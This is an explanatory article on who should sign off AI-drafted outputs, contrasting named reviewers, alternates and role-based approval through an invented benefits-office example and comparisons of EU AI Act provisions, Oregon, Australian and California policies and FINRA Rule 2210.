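# Who signs off an AI output: named reviewers, their alternates, and sign-off by role

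## What is the difference between naming a reviewer and naming a role?

An organisation that has people check AI outputs before using them must decide who does the checking. It can name a person (Officer A reads these letters) or a role (any qualified caseworker may read them).

A *named reviewer* is an individual whom the organisation has identified by name, before the output arrives, as the person who must review it. Under *role-based sign-off*, anyone who currently holds a stated job or qualification may approve the output, and nobody needs to know who that will be until someone does. An individual's name often ends up on the file in this case too, so the difference is when that person is identified.

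### A benefits office with 120 letters a day

Suppose a city benefits office decides claims for housing support, and an AI system drafts its decision letters, 120 each working day. All figures here are invented. Officer A is the named reviewer. Officer B is her *alternate*, a second person named in advance who takes over her authority in stated circumstances, such as her absence. A proper review of one letter takes 6 minutes, and a reviewer has 7 hours a day for reviews. Each officer is away on 30 of the year's 250 working days. Five percent of the drafts contain a serious error, such as a wrong amount or a refusal where the law requires a payment.

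Real offices are not so far from this. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built and tested with the Colorado department that runs the state's unemployment insurance. One model read a claim and proposed topics to follow up. The adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, picked among them, and a second model drafted questions for the claimant or the former employer. The adjudicator could reword, delete or add questions before finalising the list. The imaginary office has gone a good deal further than Colorado, where the adjudicator still made the decision and the trial used historical cases, so a bad draft cost nobody a payment.

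### One letter, from draft to post

The system drafts a letter refusing a claim from Mr Hale. The system has counted a one-off payment of back wages as monthly income, which puts him over the limit. The draft waits in a queue until Officer A reviews it by comparing it with Mr Hale's file. If she finds nothing wrong, she presses a button to give her *sign-off*, a recorded human approval without which the office may not send the letter. The letter then goes out with the evening post. This is its *release*, the moment an output leaves the organisation or takes effect.

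Review and sign-off are separate acts, even though one person often does both within a minute. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) has agencies specify both who may conduct a review and who is responsible for final approval. Someone can sign a letter without reading it, or read it carefully but have no power to stop it from being sent. If the AI system rewrites a paragraph after sign-off, the approval doesn't cover the version that is sent.

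A might ask a clerk to check the income figures. The clerk is then her *delegate*, who does the task while A remains answerable for it. The office might also have both A and a *second reviewer* check the letter. B differs from both the delegate and the second reviewer because B acts in A's place and with A's authority, and on those days A has no part in the letter.

### Responsible, accountable, liable

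Suppose A misses the mistake and Mr Hale loses his housing support. People tend to use "responsible" for three different things here. A was *responsible* for the review in the sense that it was her task. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. *Liability* is legal exposure to a penalty or to paying for harm.

The definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to an account, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible, and they can come from someone other than the forum.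 For example, an ombudsman can usually only expose a failure and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Bovens contrasts this narrow sense with a broad one, in which "accountable" is praise for people who act openly and fairly. The broad sense is common in guidance on AI. Oregon's document, for example, has the reviewer ask herself before release whether she can honestly say "If this is wrong, it's on me". That is a good frame of mind for a reviewer, but it is not yet accountability in Bovens's narrow sense, because nobody can make her explain the letter. Translation makes the confusion worse because, as Bovens points out, French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility".

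In the benefits office, the three can easily fall to different people. The clerk was responsible for the income figures and answers only to A. A answers to her manager and perhaps to the city's auditor. The director of the office may have to account to the city council for a letter she never saw. If anyone owes Mr Hale money, it is probably the city. According to Bovens, most Western countries accept that an organisation itself can be liable in civil and administrative law, usually including public bodies. Mr Hale may well get his money back without anyone discovering who read his letter, so compensation is probably the weakest reason to want a reviewer's name.

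### Four arrangements and one bad letter

The office could organise its sign-off in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | What the office settles before the letter exists | What it records at sign-off | Whom Mr Hale can identify without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open role | Any benefits caseworker may approve | That a caseworker approved | The office |
| Recorded role | Any benefits caseworker may approve | The approver's name | The office |
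| Named reviewer | A must review, or B when A is away | The approver's name | The office |
| Publicly named reviewer | A must review, or B when A is away | The approver's name | Officers A and B |

The role does not have to be a job title. In guidance it has since replaced, the State of Oregon (2025) asked for a "qualified human operator" whose seniority matched the importance of the content.

Four weeks after the letter, Mr Hale complains and the city auditor opens the file. With an open role, she learns little more than that a caseworker approved the letter at ten past two. She can interview everyone who was on shift, or ask whether the software stored a user account. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. He lists several ways round it. The auditor can hold the office itself to account, which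 doesn't require finding the caseworker and may be all that Mr Hale needs. She can hold the director responsible as head of the office. In theory she could hold every caseworker answerable for the letter, though Bovens thinks this barely compatible with modern legal and moral practice, except perhaps in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. He considers it morally far more adequate to judge each person on his or her own contribution, but the auditor can't do that because nobody recorded the contributions.

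An open role also rests on the assumption that one caseworker is about as good as another, which may be false. Magesh and colleagues write of "benefits roulette", in which the outcome of a claim may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. If caseworkers differ that much, the auditor will want to know whether the one who passed Mr Hale's letter passes more bad letters than the others do, and she can't find that out without names.

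Recording the approver's name fixes most of this with little effort. American drug regulation offers a model. The eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, a section of the federal rules on electronic records, requires a signed record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The last item is easy to neglect. A reader of the trade journal BioPharm International described an auditor who was unhappy that the company's documents often listed the names and titles of up to 10 reviewers without saying what each was supposed to review. An investigator would still have to interview everyone listed to find out who was responsible for what.

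Even a sign-off with a clear name and a clear meaning does not show that the caseworker read the letter before she clicked. The auditor would need records of her work to establish that, like those Magesh and colleagues collected in Colorado, where they logged the seconds an adjudicator spent on each decision and her edits to the AI's draft.

But a recorded role doesn't identify who was responsible when nobody signs, which is the best reason to distinguish it from a named reviewer. If a software fault sent the letter straight from the queue to the post, or the draft sat unread for a month while Mr Hale waited for an answer, the auditor would find an empty field. Every caseworker was free to pick the letter up but none of them had to, so each can truthfully say that it was someone else's.

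When A is the named reviewer and B is the alternate, A has to explain why a letter's signature field is empty, or B does if A was away that day. If the field is signed, the auditor can compare who signed with who was supposed to review the letter. The auditor can then check whether A was away if B signed, or who authorized a clerk to sign.

This works only if the office both names A beforehand and records who signs. If it only names A, it knows whose job the review was but not who did it, and may blame A for a letter she never opened. Her appointment establishes her formal position, but individual accountability, as Bovens describes it, depends on what she actually contributed. A reviewer who holds the position but contributed little can end up in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she barely controls.

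Publishing A's name lets Mr Hale, his lawyer or a local reporter put questions to her without first persuading the office to say who she is, though it adds nothing to the auditor's file. It is less certain that this makes A more accountable. Bovens counts journalists and groups of clients among the possible forums, but notes that client groups and public panels often have no power to pass judgement or impose a sanction. An organisation can also publish a role and keep the name private. The State of Oregon's *User Disclosure* suggests a label with a slot for a team or role, and the European Commission (2026) accepts a function as the public identity of whoever holds editorial responsibility for certain AI-written texts.

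### A name for the system and a name for the letter

Many rules make a person responsible for something larger than a single letter, such as an AI system or an organisation's use of it. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires government agencies to keep a register of the AI uses that fall under federal policy, with the name and email address of an "accountable use case owner" for each. The owner must ensure that the agency assesses the use for its impact, monitors it and reassesses it when required, but these duties do not include reading individual outputs.

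A system-level rule can also rely on a role. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives whoever is its chief information officer the authority to approve or refuse any use of generative AI by staff, and the officer cannot delegate this responsibility. The EU's AI Act also works mainly at the system level, because deployers (organisations or people using an AI system under their own authority) must assign suitable people to oversee each high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

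In the benefits office, suppose the head of digital services owns the drafting system and A reviews the letters. If the auditor had only an Australian-style register, she would learn who is accountable for monitoring the system but not who read Mr Hale's letter. Australian agencies may also split ownership between roles, such as business and technology roles, and owners may delegate their actions, so even that one entry can lead to several people.

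But naming a reviewer also has limits. If the auditor finds the same confusion between back wages and monthly income in dozens of other letters, the head of digital services is the more useful person to question, since they should have noticed the pattern and had someone fix it. The auditor can still fairly ask A why she did not report it. If the mistake appears only in Mr Hale's letter, the auditor will probably learn more by asking A what she checked that Tuesday.

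Some rules require names for single outputs. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires two people to separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it, though police, border, migration and asylum work may be exempt. The log must identify the people who did the checking, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which gives December 2027 as the starting date for such systems. An office with 120 letters a day can name a reviewer for each one without a great deal of paperwork. One standing instruction that A reviews every housing letter, and B does when A is away, covers all of them, provided the software stores the signer's name with each letter.

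## Which rules on AI outputs require a name, and which accept a role?

The EU's AI Act contains rules of both kinds. An organisation that publishes AI-written text can take responsibility for it without naming an individual. People must oversee high-risk AI systems, but in most cases nobody has to record who they are. The exception is matches made by remote face recognition and similar systems, for which a log must show who checked the result.

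### When published text can go without a label

Article 50(4) of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that an AI system wrote or altered it. The deployer can leave out the disclosure if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A *natural person* is a human being, and a *legal person* is an organisation with legal standing of its own, such as a company. (A separate exemption covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.)

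Mr Hale's letter falls outside this rule. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a text counts as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers can access it, which excludes private correspondence, even when it is professional. If the benefits office also had its AI system draft a web page explaining who qualifies for housing support, the city would have to either label the page or meet the conditions for leaving the label off, because the Commission lists public administration and services among the matters of public interest. The duty falls on the city as the deployer. Employees who act under its instructions, as Officer A does, are not separate deployers.

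The exemption for reviewed material covers only text. If the office illustrated the page with a realistic AI-made picture of the mayor opening a housing block that doesn't exist, the picture would need a label no matter how many officers had approved it.

### What the reviewer has to do

Article 50(4) of the Act does not define "review". The guidelines of 20 July 2026 explain what the Commission thinks the term means, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

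The Commission defines *human review* as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts. *Editorial control* means that a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, can approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance and exercises that control in practice. Either is sufficient. A caseworker who compares the housing page with the current income limits has reviewed it. A press officer who knows nothing about benefits probably can't review it in this sense, but she might still exercise editorial control if she has the authority to reject the page and makes sure that someone has checked the facts.

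These definitions depend on what the reviewer knows and does, and a role can capture most of that. The Commission's own examples work without anyone knowing the reviewer's name. In one, "a public official" approves AI-written safety warnings before they go out. In the other, professionals "in relevant functions (e.g. compliance)" review a listed company's sustainability report.

The Commission also lists things that do not count, including a spelling or grammar check, an automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and a cursory approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance. In one of its examples, a second AI system reviews and edits a set of AI-written articles, and a human editor then gives the grammar a superficial check. Those articles need a label. The exemption makes sense because an informed person has examined the text, which gives readers some of the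 protection that a label would have given them. If a cursory approval were enough, any publisher could stop labelling by adding an approval button.

So naming the reviewer does not make up for a poor review. If A approves the housing page in ten seconds, the city must label it even if her name and photograph appear at the bottom. The city meets this half of the exemption if an unnamed caseworker spends an hour on the page and finds two errors.

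### Changes after sign-off

Suppose the caseworker approves the page on Monday. On Tuesday the web team has an AI tool shorten it for mobile phones, and the tool changes "income after tax" to "income". The caseworker has never seen the sentence now on the website. Under the guidelines, content that an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates after editorial sign-off counts as AI-generated again. Any substantive AI intervention after sign-off means the exemption no longer applies.

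The meaning of "substantive" is somewhat arguable, because the Commission does not define it in this paragraph and its preceding sentence covers modified content without that limit. Correcting a misspelt street name is surely harmless. Shortening is harder to judge, since it often aims to preserve the substance but sometimes changes it. A careful office would treat every AI rewrite as a new draft, because someone has to read it to find out whether the substance has changed.

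Reading the shortened page again should also restore the exemption. The guidelines do not say this explicitly, but they accept an AI-supported translation of a human-written article if a person has reviewed the translation itself, and the same reasoning should apply here. The city therefore needs software that ties each sign-off to a particular version, because a record that somebody approved "the housing page" is of little use when the page has had four versions.

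### Who answers for the publication

Besides the review, the exemption requires someone to hold editorial responsibility. The Commission takes this to mean ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review or editorial control that came before it. It offers an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company as examples. (The board is an odd choice, since many editorial boards are neither natural nor legal persons.)

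One party can therefore review a text while another holds editorial responsibility for it, as in most of the Commission's examples. An editor-in-chief controls a newspaper article, while the publishing company holds editorial responsibility. Colleagues peer-review a post on an academic blog, and the research centre that runs the blog is responsible for it. In the benefits office, a caseworker could review the housing page and the city could hold editorial responsibility. This fits the Act's treatment of deployers, which are often organisations acting through staff.

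The public must be able to find out who is responsible. According to the guidelines, the identity and contact details should be easy to find, for example in a website's terms and conditions or the colophon of a printed publication. Here the Commission accepts a legal person, a natural person or a *function* (a position such as editor-in-chief), although the Act does not mention functions. A function cannot bear legal responsibility, so presumably a person or organisation must still be responsible, even if the public sees only the function.

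The Commission gives public accountability, trust and consistency with existing media standards as its reasons for publishing these details. It gives no separate reason for accepting a function instead of a name. But a claimant who finds a wrong income limit on the housing page mainly needs a contact who will deal with it. The title "Head of Housing Information" identifies one, and it stays correct when the head changes jobs. Neither the title nor the head's name would tell the claimant who read the page.

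Newspapers and broadcasters face differing definitions of editorial responsibility. The European Media Freedom Act defines it as effective control over selecting and organising programmes or press publications, whether or not national law makes the provider liable. The Commission wants the AI Act's term interpreted in line with media law, but its own explanation of the term is based on legal responsibility. An editor who chooses every article but whose employer carries all the legal risk fits the media definition better than the Commission's. A newspaper can probably avoid the problem by naming its publishing company.

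### What happened to "name, role and contact details"

Deployers can also sign a voluntary code of practice and use it to show that they comply. A March 2026 draft of the code required signatories who rely on the exemption to identify the natural or legal person with editorial responsibility by "name, role and contact details".

The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (10 June 2026) keeps that demand in Commitment 4, with the same words in the same brackets. The demand has always been for the details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, not for the reviewer's name. The responsible party may be a company, which has a name and an address but hardly a role. The details belong in a general policy, so the signatory writes them down once rather than for every text.

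The wording around the demand changed more. The March draft called for minimal documentation showing that the texts had undergone review or control before publication, which a cautious lawyer could have read as a duty to keep proof for each text. The final code instead requires review policies, with an overview of the measures and staff the signatory devotes to review. It expressly exempts signatories from documenting individual reviews, though they may record more about the nature of a review.

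The requirements for public disclosure also loosened. In March, signatories had to publish contact details for the natural or legal person with editorial responsibility. In June, contact details for a function became acceptable instead, and the July guidelines also accept them. A signatory can therefore publish a job title and keep the name in its files.

The final code gives media companies a separate, clearer route. Those already subject to editorial standards and media regulation, including self-regulation, can apply their existing procedures. The code's list of required details applies to "all other Signatories", which would include the benefits office. The code would not require a newspaper to record a name, although the newspaper's usual practice may well require one.

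The guidelines exclude cursory approval, but the code does not require signatories to keep the records that would reveal it. Suppose an authority suspects that nobody checked the housing page. The city produces its policy, which names the responsible head and explains that two caseworkers compare every page with the regulations. The policy contains no evidence about this page, and the code does not require the city to say which caseworkers read it.

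There is a case for accepting that gap. A publisher with hundreds of texts a day would spend much of its effort on a log that few people would ever open, and the burden would be heaviest for small organisations. The code makes the policies proportionate to a deployer's size and resources for a similar reason. Still, the exemption depends on the quality of the review, so an office that wants to be able to defend its unlabelled pages would do well to keep the reviewer's name anyway, especially since its software probably stores a user account already.

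About 190 organisations had signed one or both sections of the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and about half were small and recent companies. The signatories of the section for deployers include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and a Romanian county council, so the city would be joining other public bodies. Signing is voluntary, but to comply, a signatory must meet the measures for which the code uses "will", and national authorities will monitor them.

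### People who oversee a high-risk system

The Act treats *high-risk* systems differently, giving them extra duties because of what people use them for. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither a company nor a second AI system can fill this position.

Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to supply it in a form that lets these people understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on its output.

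None of this requires a name on record. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so a benefits office could assign oversight to "the duty caseworker" and draw up a rota. But the law's conditions apply to the people, not the job title. If one caseworker on the rota has missed the training, the office fails in its duty on her shifts. To prove compliance, it would still need to know who was on duty and what training they had.

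The duty also concerns the system, so a caseworker could oversee the drafting system by watching its error rate and stopping it when something goes wrong, without reading every letter. Mr Hale would not learn her name either. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about them, but not to name the person overseeing the system.

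These provisions do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to what Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* applies these dates to all of the chapter's first three sections except one paragraph, so Articles 12, 14 and 26 are all delayed.

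### Two people and a face match

Article 14(5) is much stricter, though it covers few outputs. Suppose a football stadium uses cameras to recognise people whom a court has banned from matches, and the system flags a man at the gate. Before the stadium acts on the identification, at least two competent, trained and authorised people must separately verify and confirm it. A steward who just agrees with her supervisor has not made a separate check. If the second steward has doubts, the stadium may not turn the man away based on that identification.

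The European Commission's text of Article 14(5) does not require names, but Article 12(3) requires that the logs of these systems be able to identify the people involved in verifying the result. The logs must also be able to record when each use began and ended, the reference database, and the input data that led to a match. Article 12(3) uses the word "identification", so a staff number that leads to one individual would probably be enough.

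The stadium could then use its records to establish who checked the match. It would not need to name those people beforehand, since any two trained stewards on shift could do the job. The Act therefore requires sign-off by role, with two people checking and a record of who they were. Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A man who complains eight months later may find that the record of the stewards' identities has been deleted.

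The exception for police work, migration, border control and asylum applies only where the two-person requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. It is unclear whether the log must then identify a lone officer who checks a match, because Article 12 refers to people who carry out the verification described in Article 14(5), and that requirement no longer applies.

Article 26(10) sets other safeguards for police who search recorded material for a suspect. They need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except when they first identify a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They must document each use in the police file and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. None of these safeguards expressly requires the file to name whoever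 checked the match.

### Oregon's test of ownership

The State of Oregon's guidance of 16 June 2026 regards human review as complete when a responsible individual confirms that an output is correct, suitable for use and "something they are willing to stand behind". That confirmation has to come from a particular person who has looked at the particular output, so a committee or a job title can't provide it.

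Yet the paperwork can name roles rather than people. For each use of AI, the agency must document what people have to review, who may review it and who is responsible for final approval. The guidance doesn't prevent an agency from entering "any senior caseworker" as the reviewer and "the unit manager" as the final approver. The agency must log individual reviewers and the content they reviewed only if it considers a log appropriate, and must check that log further only if it thinks the use calls for it.

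Agencies often don't need to create a new record, because Oregon accepts existing approvals, such as sending a document, signing it off or closing a ticket. These approvals usually happen to record a name, since emails have a sender and ticketing systems log who closed each ticket. But if the benefits office sent its letters from a shared mailbox, sending one could satisfy the guidance even though the file showed only the housing team's address.

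Oregon's worked example is a low-risk, internal use that does not affect anyone's rights. The reviewer scans the output for facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. For some repetitive processes, sampling may be enough. Uses that the state flags as higher-risk need more detailed review requirements and concrete safeguards. A refusal of housing support ought to count as higher-risk, but under the guidance, the people planning such a use decide whether those requirements include a reviewer's name.

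Oregon's test and the EU's editorial responsibility could easily make different parties responsible for the same mistake. Under Oregon's test, the caseworker who approves the housing page must be ready to take responsibility for the mistake, while under Article 50(4) the city can take responsibility without the caseworker being identified. The city's acceptance is more useful to a claimant who wants a correction or compensation, since the city can provide both. Oregon's test is meant for the moment before release, when only the caseworker can still catch the error.

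### The rules side by side

The comparison also includes Australia's federal standard and the California prison department's policy, both from the previous section.

| Rule | Whom it requires someone to identify | For a system or each output | By name or role | Publicly or internally | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Nobody expressly, though a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility | Each publication needs a responsible holder | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned |
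| European Commission guidelines, July 2026 | Holder of editorial responsibility | One entry can cover all publications | Person, organisation or function | Publicly | Not mentioned |
| European Commission code, June 2026 (signatories outside the media route) | Holder of editorial responsibility | One entry in a general policy | Name and role internally; a function is enough publicly | Both | Not mentioned |
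| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Nobody on record, though competent people must oversee | System | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Articles 12(3) and 14(5) | At least two people who verify a biometric match | Each match the deployer acts on | Individual identity | Internally, in the log | Not mentioned |
| State of Oregon guidance, June 2026 | Approved reviewers and final approver | Each AI use; single outputs only in an optional log | Either | Internally | Not mentioned |
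| Australian federal standard | Accountable owner | Each AI use | Name | In the agency's register | Owners may delegate actions |
| California prison department policy | Chief information officer | Each use of generative AI | Role | In the policy | Officer may not delegate the responsibility |

Only one of these eight rules requires an individual to be identified for each output, and it applies to biometric matches from December 2027. Even that rule allows the checkers to be identified in the log afterwards, so none of the eight requires a named reviewer in the strict sense. Some older rules on professional signatures are stricter, but they were not written with AI outputs in mind.

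The lack of any provision for alternates matters less where a rule gives the task to a city or a function, because a city doesn't depend on one person being available and a function passes to whoever next holds the post. It matters more for the stadium, which cannot act on any match the system reports that evening if it has trained only two stewards and one is ill.

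## Why would a rule insist on a name?

Most rules on AI outputs don't require a named reviewer, so anyone who wants to require one has to explain what the name adds. Supporters give several reasons, but each comes with a drawback, such as a stalled queue when the reviewer falls ill. An office can often avoid the drawback by assigning the duty to a role and recording the reviewer's name, though this works better for some of these reasons than for others.

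### Knowing that a letter is yours

Suppose ten caseworkers at the benefits office share one queue under an open role, and each assumes that a colleague will get to Mr Hale's draft. If A is the named reviewer, she and her manager both know before the draft exists that she will have to review it. She can ask for training on back wages, or complain about her workload before she misses a letter.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes a version of this problem in large organisations. When many people contribute to a harm, those who are partly responsible are less likely to realise it. Thompson, a political theorist, offers this as an observation, and measuring the effect would require experiments on shared responsibility.

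Relying on one named reviewer creates a single point of failure. A is absent 30 days a year, so at 120 letters a day, 3,600 letters a year either wait or go out unread if the office has named nobody else. Her mistakes also repeat. If she misunderstands how the rules treat back wages, she will get every letter about them wrong, whereas ten caseworkers would probably disagree often enough for someone to notice.

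A rota avoids most of this. Each Friday the office could divide the next week's letters among the caseworkers on duty, by day and by the claimant's surname. Anyone qualified can then serve, but every letter has an assigned reviewer before it arrives. The caseworker on the rota is fully a named reviewer, even if the rule specifies only the role.

### Checking that she can do the work

The city auditor can infer from a job title what training its holder ought to have, but she needs a name to check whether the holder has it. With A's name, she can look up when A took the housing course and whether it covered this year's income limits.

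An instruction that "Officer A reviews housing letters" is out of date once A resigns, and it doesn't help the office choose her successor because it leaves out what made her suitable. An instruction that assigns the letters to "a caseworker who has passed the housing course" still applies after she leaves and describes the person to look for. Australia's register of AI uses lists owners' names and email addresses, so it presumably needs correcting every time an owner changes jobs.

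So the standard is better attached to the role, and the name lets someone check whether a particular person meets it. An office can have both by writing the role into its rules and the name into its records.

### Someone to question

After a mistake, the auditor wants to talk to whoever made it. That person might explain something the auditor is unlikely to learn from a policy document, such as that the case file shows back wages and monthly pay in the same column. The office could then change the column.

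Thompson uses a much larger example, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. It deliberately assigned no individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have destroyed the commission. Its report partly blamed the failure on a lack of imagination. Thompson objects that this is little use to anyone redesigning the agencies, who would need to know which officials failed to share information and what else they could have done. So an investigator may need names even if she doesn't want to punish anyone.

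Noon (2026) claims in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* that regulators and courts look first at who raised a risk, who had oversight, and who reviewed and signed off the output, rather than at the organisation chart. Noon advises British boards on AI governance and cites no cases, so this is a practitioner's impression.

But questions to a named reviewer can turn into abuse. If an officer's full name is on every refusal she signs, an angry claimant can find her on social media or wait for her outside the office. The risk might also affect her decisions, since expecting threats after a refusal gives her a reason to approve a doubtful claim.

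The office can avoid this by printing a team name and reference number on the letter and disclosing A's name only to an auditor or a court. Mr Hale then can't question A himself, but he may still get what he wants. In the UK, as Noon notes, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human review them. The obligation falls on the organisation, so where such a right applies, a claimant can demand that someone review his case again without knowing who reviewed it first.

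### The problem of many hands

A name also makes it harder for people to hide behind a group. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) framed this problem of many hands as one of moral responsibility, which is hard to ascribe to any one official when many contribute to a decision.

Thompson was not satisfied with two of the ways round the problem that Bovens lists, holding the director responsible and holding the organisation responsible. A director who "takes responsibility" for Mr Hale's letter will probably keep her job, and Thompson warned in his 2014 article that this ritual often cuts short the search for anyone else responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did.

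In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) would rather judge individuals, using two tests. Under these tests, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it, and insofar as they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The first test is hard to apply in organisations because their members are often interchangeable. Suppose a caseworker approved Mr Hale's letter after a glance and defends herself by saying that any of the other nine would have done the same. She may well be right, but each of the nine could use the same excuse. If it clears her, it clears everyone, and nobody is responsible for the letter. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if, without any other sufficient act, the outcome would have depended on it. Without the other nine, the letter could not have gone out unless she approved it, so she is a cause of it.

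That reasoning requires only a record of who approved the letter. It helps less when a draft sits unread for a month, because nobody has signed it. All ten caseworkers contributed to the delay, since any of them could have ended it by opening the letter. But each can say she didn't know the other nine had left it alone. Thompson rejects this excuse when the ignorance is deliberate or negligent, but it seems harsh to call a caseworker negligent for not checking on nine colleagues. A doesn't have this excuse if the office told her that the letter was hers.

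The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that Thompson's phrase covers. In a *responsibility void*, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In *fragmented responsibility*, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The month's delay comes close to a void, and naming A makes someone responsible for it. Responsibility for the wrong refusal is more fragmented, because the developers let the system count back wages as monthly income, a clerk passed the figures, and A approved the letter. Naming only A can do harm here, because an investigator who has found A may not look for the others.

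Thompson doesn't expect individual blame to cover everything either, because the harm may exceed the sum of everyone's mistakes. He proposes that organisations appoint overseers, who monitor how the organisation works, make or recommend changes, and answer for it if they fail to. Overseers should be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with colleagues. In the benefits office, an overseer would watch how letters move through review. Thompson's theory therefore supports naming someone for the process at least as strongly as naming someone for each letter.

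A defender of roles can reply that the duty should stay with the city, which can pay Mr Hale and replace the software. If the city can name A as the reviewer, it may be tempted to discipline A and leave the software as it is. Thompson accepts that organisations should face legal and financial sanctions, and objects only when nobody else is held responsible. The two positions are compatible. The city owes Mr Hale a correct decision, the caseworker on duty has to review the letter, and the record shows who that caseworker was.

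### A role with a name in the file

American brokerage firms have worked in roughly this way for more than a decade under *2210. Communications with the Public*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. The rule defines a *retail communication* as written material that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal (a supervisor with the appropriate registration) must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The firm must keep a copy of the text with the principal's name and the approval date.

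A principal's registration has to cover the product. For example, FINRA explains that a principal registered only for investment companies and variable contracts can't approve an advertisement for a business development company, which invests in smaller businesses. An examiner who has the principal's name can check that registration.

The principal checks the text against the rule's content standards, which require it to be fair and balanced and prohibit misleading omissions of material facts and false or exaggerated claims. The approval requirement doesn't prescribe how she should read the text.

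The rule exempts some retail communications from prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums. If no principal approved a text before its first use, the record must instead name the person who prepared or distributed it.

Yet a firm doesn't have to choose the principal in advance, because anyone with the right registration will do. This is a recorded role, in the terms used for the benefits office. It gives an investigator someone to question and lets her check that person's competence, but it doesn't establish at the start of the week which texts a principal is responsible for.

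Registration doesn't guarantee good texts either. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives results for about 177,000 retail communications that firms filed between 2023 and 2025. The rule requires a principal's approval before filing, so a principal should have approved all of them. FINRA's staff found that 24 percent of those filed before use and 10 percent of those filed afterwards failed to comply, roughly 18,000 in total. Among filings by new firms in their first year, 69 percent failed. There is no comparison group without principals, so approval may have prevented many more failures. Still, the figures suggest that registration is only weak evidence that someone can do this job.

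### When an AI system writes the message

FINRA applies Rule 2210 to AI-written text. In May 2024, it told firms that a chatbot's messages may count as retail communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) reports that FINRA expects firms to review and retain such messages accordingly. A firm is responsible for what it sends, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

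Prior approval is hard to apply to chatbots, however. The principal has to see the text before the customer does, but the chatbot writes its answer while the customer waits. Whether a text needs approval also depends on how widely the firm distributes it and whether it recommends an investment or promotes a product, which the firm may not know beforehand. FINRA acknowledges that such distinctions are hard to apply to AI-written text, and that the speed and volume of that text add to the difficulty.

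In July 2026 it therefore proposed to stop requiring a principal's approval before every use. Each firm would write procedures that say which kinds of retail communication need prior approval, based on risk factors such as the product's complexity, the medium and the firm's past problems. A firm that didn't review everything beforehand would have to train its staff, monitor what they send out, and keep evidence that it does so. For AI-written texts, the firm could consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool, which would shift attention to them from the person who approved the message.

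The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and the old requirement still applies. Any change would need a separate filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and its approval (Mondaq, *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review*). The SEC approved an amendment to Rule 2210 on 15 October, but it concerns forecasts of investment performance (National Law Review, *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*).

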